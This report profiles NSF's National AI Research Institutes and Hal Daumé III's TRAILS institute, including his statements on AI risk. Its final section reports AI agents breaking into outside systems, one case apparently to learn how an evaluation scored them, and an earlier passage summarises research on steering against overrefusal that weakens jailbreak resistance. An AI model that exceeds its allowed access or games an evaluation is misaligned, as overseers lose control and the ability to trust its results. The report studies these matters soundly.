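# Directors of the NSF's National AI Research Institutes and their views on AI risk

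## How the NSF institutes program works and who runs it

The National AI Research Institutes are federally funded groups of US universities that study artificial intelligence together. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research outside medicine, leads the program. According to Gibson's *New NSF AI Research Institutes to push forward the frontiers*, NSF launched it in October 2019 with the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and Transportation as partners. The first seven institutes followed in August 2020. Each institute has a lead university, several partner universities and about $20 million over five years. Its director is an academic who is usually also its principal investigator (PI), the researcher who answers to NSF for the award.

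Most of the institutes apply AI to fields such as agriculture, chemistry, particle physics or education. A smaller number study whether people have good reason to rely on AI systems. The clearest example is the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which the computer scientist Hal Daumé III directs from the University of Maryland.

### The money and where it comes from

In its first call for proposals, NSF (2019) offered each institute between $16 million and $20 million over four or five years through a cooperative agreement, which federal agencies use when they expect to stay substantially involved in the work. Under an ordinary grant, they mostly just receive reports after providing the money. NSF pays in stages. HigherGov, a website that tracks federal awards, shows the first award to Georgia Tech's AI Institute for Advances in Optimization (AI4OPT) starting at $4.8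 million and growing to $19.7 million. The announced total is not guaranteed, because NSF's calls make it subject to the availability of funds.

NSF often shares the cost of the institutes with other funders. The Department of Agriculture covers the whole cost of several farming institutes. Companies began contributing in the 2021 round, when NSF signed up Accenture, Amazon, Google and Intel. Amazon and Google, for example, help pay for an institute on AI in the care of older adults. In 2023, IBM and the Department of Homeland Security put money into a cybersecurity institute. The Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, agreed to split the cost of new astronomy institutes evenly with NSF. The TRAILS award comes from NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, with no corporate co-funder.

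### Award rounds and the present count

When NSF announced the first seven institutes, NSF official Erwin Gianchandani called them "a first installment" (HPCwire, 2020). New rounds have followed in most years since.

| Year | New institutes | Running total | Money announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 7 | Up to $20 million each |
| 2021 | 11 | 18 | $220 million |
| 2023 | 7 | 25 | $140 million |
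| 2024 | 2 | 27 | Up to $40 million, half from the Simons Foundation |
| 2025 | 2 | 29 | $100 million, which also paid for three renewals and a coordinating hub |
| 2026 | 1 | 30 | $21.5 million |

The latest official count is 29 institutes, with about 1,000 people doing research at them, according to NSF AIVO (2025), the network's coordinating office at the University of California, Davis. In July 2026, NSF funded a thirtieth, the Institute for Human-AI Cooperation (HAIC) at the University of Delaware. It will build AI that works alongside physical therapists, according to UDaily's *UD to Lead $21.5 Million NSF National AI Institute*.

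The program has funded 30 institutes in total. The number still operating is lower, or soon will be, because the University of Oklahoma's institute for trustworthy AI in weather and climate (AI2ES) lost its funding and is spending what it has left.

HAIC is probably a late winner of the last competition rather than the start of a new round. Its award number has the prefix that NSF gives to proposals from fiscal year 2024. NSF had planned two or more awards in that competition under the theme "Strengthening AI", but in 2025 it announced only one that fits, Brown University's institute on AI assistants (ARIA).

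### "Trustworthy AI" as a funding theme

NSF picks the themes for each round, and applicants have to fit one of them. "Trustworthy AI" has been a theme twice. It was in the 2019 call, and of the seven winners, AI2ES is the one that matches it. It returned in the call for the 2023 round, when NSF planned roughly one award for the theme, and TRAILS won. The seven research areas of the 2021 round did not include trust, although NSF described the University of Washington's institute that year as working on "safe, real-time learning and control" of physical systems.

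The 2019 text matters because it shows what NSF meant by the word. It covers four properties:

- A system should be reliable. For critical uses that could mean a formal guarantee of worst-case performance, and it includes holding up against inputs that an attacker has designed to fool it.
- It should explain its conclusions in terms its users understand, including how confident it is.
- It should not leak the personal data in its training set.
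- It should not show socially harmful bias.

NSF added that an institute on this theme should study governance and ethics as well as technology.

All of these are properties of deployed systems that affect other people. NSF did not ask for work on existential risk in its "trustworthy AI" theme, which does not mention AI pursuing its own goals, escaping human control or causing human extinction. This omission is not very surprising for a document from 2019, and NSF did list "AI safety, security, and privacy" among relevant research areas elsewhere in the same call.

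NSF (2021) opened the theme for the 2023 round by saying that more trustworthy AI "is key to accelerating its acceptance and adoption", and the 2019 version began in much the same way. On that reasoning, trust is valuable because it gets people to use AI. A researcher who concludes that people already rely too much on some system is doing good work on trustworthiness but not obviously speeding up adoption.

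These are the institutes whose subject is trust, safety or people working directly with AI:

| Institute | Lead university | Director | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAILS | University of Maryland | Hal Daumé III | Trust in AI, participatory design and governance |
| AI2ES | University of Oklahoma | Amy McGovern | Trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coasts |
| ARIA | Brown University | Ellie Pavlick | Safer AI assistants that adapt to their users |
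| HAIC | University of Delaware | Cathy Wu | AI as a teammate for clinicians and patients |

Two other institutes from the 2023 round work on related topics. Carnegie Mellon University leads one on decisions in disasters and public health, and the University of California, Santa Barbara leads one on AI agents that defend computer networks under human supervision.

### What a director decides and what NSF decides

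NSF requires every institute to have a lead PI, a managing director or project manager, a management team and an outside advisory board, but applicants choose the research questions and partner universities within the theme and draw up the budget. After the award, the director and senior colleagues decide how the work proceeds. AI4OPT, for example, held a retreat in November 2026 to plan its second five years. By its account, NSF staff welcomed the leaders, who then met for three hours to set expectations. Afterward, each research group wrote its own goals for one, three and five years out.

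Directors also shape who enters the field. The physics institute at MIT (IAIFI) runs a postdoctoral fellowship. Of the eight researchers who have finished it, three now have faculty positions and others went to AI companies or startups.

NSF's power lies mostly in selecting institutes and deciding whether each one gets a second award. It sets the themes, decides how many institutes to fund and picks the winners. For the 2023 round, it required a preliminary proposal in January 2022 and a full one that May. Each university could lead at most two bids, and each senior researcher could join only one. NSF announced the winners in May 2023, sixteen months after the first deadline.

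The program sits in the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, part of NSF's computing directorate, and NSF lists James Donlon and Erion Plaku as program leads. Michael Littman, who used to head the division, works on reinforcement learning (training a system through the consequences of its actions). Scallan (2026) interviewed him in October 2026 for *From teaching machines to teaching people*, mostly about what reinforcement learning still can't do. Littman said that deep neural networks had made the technique's old problems "more solved in a practical sense" without making them better understood, and that today's methods need far too much data to learn from experience in the physical world. He considered mathematics an exception, because a computer can check a proof and feed the result back into training. He thought the field was "very far behind" on robots that can find their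 way around someone's house, and doubted that warehouses full of practicing robots would fix that.

These remarks are about capability. Someone who holds that view might expect dangerous autonomy in the physical world to arrive late, but it would be a stretch to read a position on AI risk into the remarks. The calls for proposals are better evidence of how NSF itself has understood the risk.

### Renewal

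The first call promised no second award. NSF opened the possibility later, and an institute that wants one has to compete for it. The fullest public account of the procedure is Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), a post by a company that sells grant-writing software. It summarizes NSF's guidance roughly like this:

1. In the fourth year, the director talks to the NSF program officer about a renewal.
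2. The team writes a new proposal and files it with the fourth annual review, or at the latest by the end of October in the fifth year.
3. Outside experts review it. NSF may give them the institute's annual evaluation reports, so paperwork from the first years can count in the decision.
4. NSF decides about six months later.

The post should be treated with some caution because it places AI4OPT among the original seven institutes, although NSF funded it in 2021, and its headline leaves out most of the renewals. But its timetable fits AI4OPT's case. The institute's first award began in October 2021, so a proposal filed by October 2025 would have received a decision in spring 2026, well before the second award began in October 2026.

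At least six institutes have won a second award. In July 2025 NSF renewed three from the 2020 group: the University of Texas at Austin's institute on the foundations of machine learning, the University of Colorado Boulder's on AI in classrooms, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's on designing molecules. IAIFI, from the same group, was renewed in June 2026. MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute* reports that its funding rose from $4 million to $4.98 million a year, or about $24.9 million over five years. Mike Williams is running IAIFI while its director, Jesse Thaler, is on sabbatical.

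Two institutes from the 2021 group were renewed next. Tang (2026), in *NSF Awards $20M to USC and Collaborators to Renew AI Institute*, describes AI4OPT's new $20 million award, which lasts until 2031. Pascal Van Hentenryck of Georgia Tech still leads the institute, but the University of Southern California's share more than doubled, to $5.6 million, and the work now falls into four areas, two on methods and two on power grids and supply chains. Johnson (2026), in *$18.4M NSF Renewal Expands AI-ALOE's Mission*, reports that Ashok Goel's institute on adult education, also at Georgia Tech, was renewed until 2031 as well. Its tools reached more than 50,000 learners in the first five years. The new question for its second phase is how adults carry a skill from one job to another.

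Four of the five institutes that NSF funded in 2020 have won renewal (the Department of Agriculture paid for the other two). The exception is AI2ES, the only one from the "Trustworthy AI" theme. There is little evidence that its subject was the reason. Granted quotes an NSF spokesperson who gave no scientific reason and said only that further awards "remain possible, subject to appropriations". In the same year NSF chose to fund ARIA, whose aims include safer assistants.

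The seven institutes from 2023, including TRAILS, come up next. They are in their fourth year, when, under the guidance, directors start talking to NSF. They cannot enter a new competition instead, since Granted found none scheduled as of September 2026.

### NSF since 2025

NSF, which will judge those proposals, lost its director in April 2025, when Sethuraman Panchanathan resigned. He had led the agency since the program's first year of awards. NSF also terminated more than a thousand research grants that spring. The White House then asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half. Congress refused and gave NSF about $8.75 billion for fiscal year 2026, slightly less than the year before.

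NSF also changed how it described the institutes' purpose over the same period. In May 2023 it introduced the new group as part of a federal effort on "AI-related opportunities and risks", and described TRAILS as giving attention to ethics, human rights and people left out of mainstream AI. In July 2025 it presented the next awards as a way to secure American leadership, in line with a White House plan for "global AI dominance". That announcement referred to safety mainly through one adjective in its description of ARIA. The research may have changed much less than the press releases, because directors write their proposals long before NSF announces the awards.

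On September 29, 2026, the White House issued Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NSF is now rewriting its public material to use "super intelligence" for everything it used to call AI, from crop models to classroom software, though the institutes still have "AI" in their names. In debates about AI risk, superintelligence has a narrower meaning, a system far more capable than any human. On its *Super Intelligence* page, which lists the institutes, NSF says it has funded "super intelligence research since the early 1960s" and now spends over $700 million a year on it.

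## The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law &amp; Society under Hal Daumé III

Hal Daumé III is a professor of computer science and language science at the University of Maryland. His field is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language and led to ChatGPT. He has directed TRAILS since it began in 2023. That year he also worked at Microsoft Research in New York, in its machine learning and fairness groups. By fall 2024 he was also directing the university's new campus-wide Artificial Intelligence Interdisciplinary Institute at Maryland (AIM), according to Maryland Today's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech*.

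In *Hal Daumé III is a Language Person*, a TRAILS interview from around the end of 2023, Daumé said he went into the field because he loved language, math and computers. He began to consider the technology's effects on society later, when systems he had been building for fun started to affect people.

Much of his technical work is on systems that learn from ordinary interaction. In one of his examples, live translation software could use a listener's request to repeat something as a sign that it had translated the last sentence badly, without anyone stopping to rate it. He has also worked on the related problem of getting systems to ask for help. In a 2022 paper by Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, listed on TRAILS's page *Hal Daumé III, Director*, a simulated navigation agent learned when to request information from an assistant. In places it had not seen before, it completed up to seven times as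 many tasks with this help as it did alone.

He also works on fairness. In 2020 Blodgett, Barocas, Daumé and Wallach surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that many were vague about what the harm was and who suffered it. They recommended starting from the experience of the people a system affects, which later became the main idea behind TRAILS.

### How TRAILS began and who leads it

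Daumé had been through NSF's competition before and found it too much work to repeat the following year. According to BestColleges' *Three Universities, National Science Foundation Take on AI’s Trustworthiness*, he was undecided about the next round when David Broniatowski of George Washington University suggested a joint bid with Morgan State University. They built the bid around participation. The last stage was a day of questions from NSF, which Daumé called "one of the more intense four or five hours of my life."

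NSF announced the $20 million award on May 4, 2023. Cornell University is the fourth academic member. The other partners at the launch included NIST, which is also a funder, and smaller organizations such as Arthur AI and FinRegLab. The institute divides its research into four themes, which the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out along with their leaders:

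- Participatory design, under Katie Shilton, a Maryland professor of information who specializes in ethics. Researchers ask the people a system will affect what they need, and turn the answers into designs, courses and tools.
- Methods, under Tom Goldstein, a Maryland computer scientist. This group tries to build those people's values into machine learning algorithms.
- Sense-making, under Broniatowski, a systems engineer who is also the institute's deputy director. His group studies how people interpret AI systems, and whether features meant to earn trust do so for good reason.
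- Governance, under Susan Ariel Aaronson, who studies international affairs and data policy at George Washington. Her theme covers the rules and institutions around AI and how the public can take part in them. Its main product is advice for the people who write or apply the rules.

Virginia Byrne, who studies higher education, leads the community projects on AI in education and Morgan State's part of the institute. Valerie Reyna, a specialist in human judgment, leads Cornell's part. NIST works with the institute on benchmarks, test beds and certification methods.

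TRAILS is also linked to the government's work on AI safety. According to its news page, the University of Maryland joined a national consortium on AI trustworthiness and safety and expected TRAILS to contribute significantly. The page lists no later result from the consortium, so it's hard to say what the membership achieved.

### What Daumé means by trust

Daumé defines trust roughly as willingness to hand something over to someone else when doing so puts you at real risk. Someone using Google Maps trusts it not to send them into a river. If nothing bad could happen, trust would be unnecessary. Trust is therefore personal, because the same error can harm one person far more than another.

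His main example is an 18-wheeler passing his car on the highway. He trusts that it won't change lanes and hit him, although he knows nothing about the driver. He does know that the driver needed a license, that regulations govern truck construction, that the back of the truck has a phone number for complaints, and that there is insurance. The license and the construction rules make a crash less likely. The phone number and the insurance matter after something goes wrong, and they presumably give the driver and the trucking company a reason to be careful beforehand.

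A job applicant whose résumé goes through an employer's screening software didn't choose to use that software, much as nobody in the car chose to use the truck. Advice on how to use AI well would do little for the applicant, who depends on someone else having checked the software and on having somewhere to complain.

In Daumé's view, trust depends on the person, the system and the institutions that hold someone accountable. This is broader than NSF's 2019 definition of trustworthy AI, which was mostly a list of properties a system should have. People could reasonably refuse to rely on a system with all of those properties if nobody would answer for its mistakes. Daumé thinks the institutions are the hard part, because driver licensing, traffic lights and seatbelts took a long time to arrive and AI changes faster than cars did.

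On this account, people overtrust a system when they rely on it for something it can't do, and undertrust it when they avoid it even though it would have helped them. Daumé warned at the launch that organizations can give up their own power by overtrusting. The aim is for people's trust to match how trustworthy the system is, which means trusting a bad system less.

TRAILS is not always this careful in its publicity. In its grant announcement, TRAILS (2025) says its research "will increase trust in AI", and Daumé adds that people who don't trust AI "won't want to use it." This is close to NSF's argument about adoption. TRAILS may just have worded the announcement with its funder in mind. Increasing trust is also compatible with making sure trust is deserved, whenever a system deserves more trust than it gets.

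Matching trust to trustworthiness requires some agreement on what trustworthiness is. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper based on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington, finds no such agreement. It traces the disagreement to four worldviews with different ideas of what counts as knowledge. If that's right, better benchmarks from NIST will help but won't resolve it.

### Seed grants

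TRAILS spends part of its award on seed grants, which fund first results that teams can use to apply for larger grants elsewhere.

| Announced | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8 | Just over $1.5 million |
| September 2024 | 5 | $685,000 |
| July 2025 | 7 | Just over $750,000 |
| August 2026 | 5 | Just over $515,000 |

The four rounds of seed funding total about $3.45 million, roughly a sixth of the $20 million. The average grant has fallen from almost $190,000 to a little over $100,000. Projects in the first round included chatbots to help people quit smoking and animal-like robots to assist the caregivers of autistic children, according to *TRAILS AI Institute Announces First Round of Seed Funding* (2024), a notice from UMIACS, Maryland's computing research institute.

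Ventsias (2026) reported the latest round on August 5. In one of its projects, which belongs to sense-making, Broniatowski and Reyna will use reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to study why people react differently to the same failure. They want to know whether explanations that fit a person's values restore trust better than technical detail does. The project will need some care because an explanation that restores trust in an unrepaired system would produce overtrust.

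In a governance project from the same round, Shilton, Joseph Dunne and Jwan Khisro will study how local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C., put general principles about AI into everyday practice. They will look at how officials define trustworthy AI and where officials involve the public in decisions, then write guidance for other cities and counties.

### Blind users and an AI description app

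The institute's recent studies show its approach better than the grant lists do. In *Say It My Way* (2026), Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues studied how blind people use Be My AI, a feature of a phone app that describes photos and answers questions about them. Daumé and Hernisa Kacorri, also at Maryland, were the senior members of the team. Eleven blind adults tried the app on five tasks in the lab, where the researchers taught them ways to steer it, such as asking for less detail or explaining their goal. They then used it in daily life for ten days and discussed the results in a long interview. The study collected 418 interactions, 363 of them from the ten-day diary period.

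In a typical diary interaction, the user entered 10 words and the app produced 160. Users couldn't send a question with the first photo, so they had to get a general description before asking what they wanted to know. Six of the eleven considered this a serious limitation. Most didn't take naturally to the steering techniques and mainly asked questions instead. One said she had forgotten about the techniques because she is used to simply asking when she needs to know something.

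Participants reported success in at least 286 of the diary interactions, or 79%. Many failures came from photos that missed the relevant text, and the app gave little help with aiming the camera. Others were plain errors. The app told one woman her bag of salad had expired in February 2024, which she knew couldn't be right. But a few people accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check.

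Those last cases are overtrust in Daumé's sense, and they also weaken the 79% figure. Success here means the user was satisfied, and a user who can't detect an error may be satisfied with a wrong answer. The sample is also small, and participants chose which interactions to submit. Still, the complaints are specific enough for a developer to act on. Participants wanted to switch between long and short answers, to hear where things were relative to themselves instead of the photo's frame, and to have a way to verify an answer when the stakes were high.

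TRAILS has tried to meet some of these needs itself. According to UMIACS, TRAILS summer fellows designed an app called VerifAI, with blind and low-vision people taking part from the start. The app checks the AI's answers and can ask for a clearer photo when an answer might otherwise be wrong. Farnaz Zamiri Zeraati, a doctoral student and a lead author of the diary study, oversaw the team.

### Traces of AI style in edited text

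A second study found a gap between what people feel about an AI system's output and what a measurement shows. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can edit an AI draft into their own style. TRAILS's NSF grant paid for part of the work, and Daumé is the last author. The team preregistered its hypotheses and analyzed results from 81 participants. Each participant picked six kinds of writing in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some texts alone. For the others, they supplied the details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft, and they edited it.

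The researchers compared styles using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar styles. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, where 0.5 is moderate and anything above 1 is large.

- Editing moved the drafts toward the participant's own unassisted style (0.55) and away from typical AI text (0.41).
- The edited texts were still much closer to AI text than to the participant's own writing (1.43).
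- Edited texts by different people resembled each other more than their unassisted texts did (1.42).
- Participants rated their edited texts as just as true to their style as the ones they had written alone (a difference of 0.01).

Afterward, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit an AI draft for such writing in the future, 20 would write alone, and three would use the draft unedited.

Baumler and colleagues give two explanations for the gap. People may miss features of AI style that are less well known than the em dash, or the model may pick up on statistical patterns that people don't consider part of their style and so have no reason to correct. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the editors, since each person's unassisted texts were on different tasks from the edited ones. Nobody was going to send the letters, which might have made people less particular.

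The result matters for participatory research in general, because asking people is a good way to find out what they want and what annoys them but a poor way to detect effects that only show up across a group. If the researchers had only asked participants whether the edited text sounded like them, participants would have said yes. The researchers would have missed that everyone's texts were becoming more alike, because no single writer can see that.

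Cao, Domingo and colleagues (2023), including Daumé and Shilton, compared research on automated content moderation with the needs of volunteers who run online communities, to see whether researchers were solving the right problem. Researchers had concentrated on detecting toxic and hateful posts, but the volunteers also had to enforce other rules. In 2026, Maryland researchers studied where language models could help these volunteers and concluded that parts of the job still need human judgment.

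### Reaching companies outside the institute

Most people use AI from companies that have no obligation to listen to TRAILS. The diary study can show that blind users want shorter answers, but the company that makes the app decides whether they get them. OpenAI has the same kind of control on a larger scale, and Daumé criticized it for letting a small and fairly uniform group of people make decisions that affect so many others.

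At the institute's launch, Daumé said in Technical.ly's *With NSF support, a group of tech and policy experts teamed up* that the voices of companies like Google and Microsoft "get heard loudly already", and that he wanted to start with a network of smaller companies and public bodies that AI strongly affects. Such organizations often buy AI systems, and a buyer can ask for changes or refuse the product. The local government project fits this plan well.

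TRAILS also pays for work that needs less cooperation from the companies. In 2025 it funded Adam Aviv, Jan Tolsdorf and Michelle Mazurek to develop open-source software that lets outsiders test language models for the properties they care about. Another team is studying public competitions in which people try to find flaws in generative AI. The institute has also run workshops and seminars on Capitol Hill, which makes sense if trust depends on laws and regulators as much as Daumé's truck example implies.

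There is little evidence so far that any of this changes commercial systems. VerifAI shows that participation can shape an app when the institute builds it. A 2024 seed project on AI tools for teachers led to further grants, including $4.5 million from the Gates and Walton foundations. But TRAILS's grant announcements and news page give no example of a large AI company changing a product because of the institute's research. Some influence could be hidden, since companies don't always say where an idea came from and any developer can use the diary study's public data. For now, the case for participation is much stronger for systems TRAILS or a willing partner builds than for the general-purpose models most people use.

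The institute's NSF award runs from June 1, 2023 to an estimated end date of May 31, 2028, according to the University of Maryland College of Information's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*. On NSF's usual timetable, a renewal proposal would be due by about October 2027. Daumé said in 2023 that the team would also look for other partners and investment to keep TRAILS going after the first five years.

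## What Hal Daumé III has said about AI risk

TRAILS studies how people come to rely on AI systems that already affect them, and Daumé's public statements on risk have mostly stayed close to that subject. In the clearest of them, from 2023 and early 2024, he worried about bias, misuse and hype, and rejected the idea that AI was close to turning on humanity. He doesn't appear to have published an updated view on that idea, although the events of 2026 are relevant to it.

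### Misuse and snake oil in 2023

In June 2023, a month after NSF announced TRAILS, Daumé described his concerns in the University of Maryland's *Hal Daumé III Navigates the Risks and Ethical Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. He listed bias, fairness and privacy, and thought two kinds of misuse, election interference and hacking, needed immediate attention. Both were becoming easier as AI got better at gathering information and drawing inferences from it. He also thought it dangerous that AI would let less skilled people run spear phishing campaigns, in which an attacker tailors a fraudulent message to one victim.

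Daumé said that understanding the risks had to start with the people the technology affects most. This applies the participatory approach of TRAILS to risk. It works well for harms that have already happened, because a rejected job applicant or a blind app user can describe what went wrong. It is less useful for dangers that nobody has experienced yet, so a researcher who starts this way will probably end up working on present harms.

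Around the same time, he complained in a Yahoo Finance article that "there's a lot of snake oil out there," because companies were selling how the technology worked instead of what it could accomplish. TRAILS reprinted the article on its website as *AI Snake Oil is Here, and It's a Distraction, says Daumé*, a headline that attributes more to him than the article quotes. The argument that hype distracts from safety is mostly the reporter's, and the plea to concentrate on short-term harms came from Siddharth Garg of New York University. Daumé's own complaint was about how companies sell AI, and someone who worries a great deal about extinction could agree with it.

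### The Roadmap interview

Daumé gave his fullest statement on AI risk to the magazine *Roadmap*, in an interview that TRAILS republished without a date. It appeared sometime in the winter of 2023–24. The interviewer mentions "the recent drama at OpenAI", meaning the board's firing and rehiring of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, and UMIACS posted a notice of the interview on February 28, 2024.

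The interviewer asked how he weighed the "Terminator scenario" against problems such as algorithmic bias and lost jobs. "I definitely don't subscribe to the existential risk camp," Daumé answered. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. He gave three reasons:

- AI systems harm people today, and everyone has a part in fixing that. Some of the work is research. Some of it is committing to best practices, passing regulation or enforcing rules already on the books.
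- He saw "zero evidence that we're even remotely close" to a rogue AI that decides people are in its way and kills them. It baffled him that anyone could look at ChatGPT and think of killer robots, when "we can barely get a robot arm to pick up a plate."
- The dangers he found realistic, such as deepfakes, misinformation and hacking, involve a person who sets out to do harm. "The real concern is a bad guy with an AI, not bad AI."

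The point about present harms is true, but it doesn't show that a later danger is small. It works better as an argument about priorities, since attention and money are limited.

Daumé's "zero evidence" claim is about how near the danger was, so it could become outdated even if it was right when he made it. Many people who worry about existential risk would have agreed that ChatGPT itself was no threat, because their argument was about what companies would build later. In the same interview, Daumé said that image and video generation had become so good that two years earlier he would have said "No way." That is a reason to be somewhat cautious about his judgment of what was far off. The robot arm is weak evidence, since a program with a network connection can do plenty of damage without one.

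### What he conceded

Daumé agreed with "the existential risk crowd" on one point, that today's AI systems are "pretty underconstrained". They do a lot that nobody told them to do. When someone types five words into an image generator, the software fills in the rest of a detailed picture.

Daumé gave the example of a person asking for a picture of "a wintery scene with a fireplace". Including a cat would probably be fine, but including a naked person probably wouldn't, although the request ruled out neither. People share an enormous number of such expectations, and a tool would be useless if users had to state them all. He called this the alignment problem, and asked how people can communicate common ground to machines "in a way they can adhere to".

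Daumé concedes quite a lot here, because alignment is also the central problem for people who fear extinction. They expect trouble from a very capable system that pursues its goal and ignores what everyone took for granted. Daumé described the same defect but disagreed about how bad the results could get. In an image generator, the defect produces an embarrassing picture that someone can delete. The stakes are higher with more autonomous systems, which can do more before a person checks on them.

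Daumé also said that if he had a magic wand, he would get people to stop worrying about autonomous systems and build ones that help people. He prefers the term "augmented intelligence". A designer would find out what someone needs, automate the parts that person dislikes and leave the rest alone, because people enjoy doing some hard things. His reasons were mostly about usefulness. For example, a self-driving truck can drive, but truck drivers also repair their trucks. This approach should also make systems somewhat safer, because a person working alongside a system can catch its mistakes early.

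### Later statements

Daumé has returned most often to augmentation, or AI that helps workers rather than replacing them. His list of talks shows that he gave one called "Forget Automation, Let's Augment" in February 2024 and again in September 2025. In *Hal Daumé, Amy Cyphert and Pamela Isom*, an episode of the podcast AI or Not recorded at a TRAILS conference in February 2025, he explained why the field keeps moving toward replacement. He said a company that wants to replace workers already has the data, because it can record what they produce and train a system to reproduce it. To help them, the company has to understand how they work and which tools they use at each step, and their output doesn't contain that information. He called augmentation the harder intellectual problem and studying automation "kind of a boring perspective".

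The closest thing to an update on existential risk is Sorbonne University's *AI, Language, and Ethics with Hal Daumé III*, an undated interview from his sabbatical in Paris around 2024–25. Daumé said public debate portrayed AI as either saving everyone or destroying everyone, and that "both of those are caricatures." He added that he wouldn't work in the field if he saw no potential in it, and that he recognized the risks. The risks he then described were social biases. The "caricatures" remark is milder than "zero evidence", but it doesn't show how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

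In the Roadmap interview, Daumé was "extremely pessimistic" about a US law on AI, because Congress hadn't even passed one on data privacy. He was shocked that President Biden had issued an executive order on AI at all in October 2023, though he pointed out that Congress controlled the money for it. Amy Cyphert, a law professor who appeared with him on the podcast, noted that rescinding the order was one of the new Trump administration's first acts.

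In Paris, Daumé said data protection should be the core of AI regulation, since so much harm comes from using data in ways nobody intended. He thought the European Union's AI Act was promising, if a bit restrictive. He also liked that some US states regulate automated decisions, because a legislature can define those more clearly than "AI". These rules fit the harms he talks about most, such as unfair screening of job applicants, but they would do much less about an AI system that breaks into a computer network, since a break-in needn't involve personal data.

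Daumé expected AI to take over tasks within a job more often than the whole job. He worried that companies would pursue efficiency in ways that reduced people's autonomy and satisfaction. He mentioned a study in which programmers who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were faster and happier because it handled the tedious parts.

Between December 2023 and December 2025 he gave a talk titled "Generative AI: How Does It Work and What Are the Real Risks?" to audiences that included CIA University, federal prosecutors in Maryland and a State Department briefing for visitors from New Zealand. In September 2025 he told a Washington Post summit that the key question was how to make AI "uplifting for all of society", according to the University of Maryland's *‘Make AI a Force That Is Uplifting for All,’ UMD Leaders Urge*. In May 2026 he joined a panel in Baltimore after a screening of *The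 AI Doc*, a documentary in which a father-to-be grapples with the perils and promises of AI, according to Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026). Existential risk would have been hard to avoid that evening, and he may well have discussed it. But without a published statement, "zero evidence" is best read as his view in the winter of 2023–24, though he may still hold it.

### Research on alignment

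Daumé has addressed the point he conceded more fully in his recent research than in his interviews. He has a grant from the Science of Trustworthy AI program at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. Schmidt Sciences lists him as a grantee in *Hal Daumé III* but doesn't name the project. It is almost certainly "Causally Grounded Inference-Time Intervention for Robust Model Alignment", since he gave a talk with that title at the program's meeting in March 2026.

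Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists the project and describes the program's aims, which include forecasting misalignment in the most advanced systems and overseeing AI with superhuman abilities. These aims are much closer to the concerns of the existential risk camp than anything in NSF's "trustworthy AI" theme, but accepting the money doesn't commit Daumé to all of them. The call for this group of projects offered Schmidt Sciences grants of up to $500,000 for 12 to 18 months of work.

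The grant and TRAILS helped pay for *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026), a paper on the side effects of correcting a language model by steering it. Steering changes a model's behavior while it runs, without retraining. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. In the usual form of steering, researchers find a direction *w* in those numbers that corresponds to some behavior, and replace each internal state *h* with *h* + α*w*, where α sets the strength of the change.

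Goyal and Daumé mainly tested overrefusal, in which models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse harmless ones that look harmful, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried five steering methods on four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They checked whether each method fixed the overrefusal and whether the model still refused harmful requests, both with and without a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safeguards) in front.

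These results are for the largest model, using a method called partial orthogonalization. The method removes the part of the overrefusal direction that overlaps with genuine refusal, so it should leave genuine refusal unchanged.

| Test | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless questions that look harmful | 84% | 93% |
| Safety score on openly harmful requests | 0.97 | 0.94 |
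| Safety score on harmful requests with a jailbreak | 0.55 | 0.30 |

A developer who ran only the first two tests would conclude that the fix had worked. Other methods and models showed the same pattern, though the damage was much smaller in some. The likely cause is that a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless inside the model. Steering makes the model more willing to answer anything that looks harmless, so it answers the disguised requests too. Developers could include known jailbreaks when they tune the method, but Goyal and Daumé doubt that this would protect against new ones.

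A jailbreak needs a person who wants to misuse the model, so the paper fits Daumé's "bad guy with an AI". It also shows how hard it is to get a machine to adhere to an expectation, even when developers know exactly what they want and have access to the model's internals.

### The claims against the events of 2026

The claim that AI harms people today has held up well, and Daumé's group is still adding evidence for it. In November 2026, Daumé announced a paper on how a language model's summary of a résumé can change with the applicant's name, which can destabilize hiring decisions.

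His claim about bad guys has held up less well. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently mainly to learn how a cybersecurity evaluation was scoring them. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests it had told them were simulations.

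Nobody in these cases was using AI to commit a crime. People made mistakes, such as leaving Anthropic's test systems connected to the internet, but carelessness doesn't make someone "a bad guy", and the models carried out the break-ins. Daumé deserves credit for naming hacking as an urgent danger in 2023, though he expected the hacker to be human.

No agent in these incidents was trying to take over or get rid of people. The scenario he called science fiction has not happened, and a robot arm still has trouble in an ordinary kitchen. But "zero evidence" would be hard to defend as a description of 2026. The existential risk argument depends on AI systems pursuing a goal past limits that people meant them to respect, and these systems did that. It also depends on AI systems becoming far more capable and impossible to stop, which the incidents don't show.

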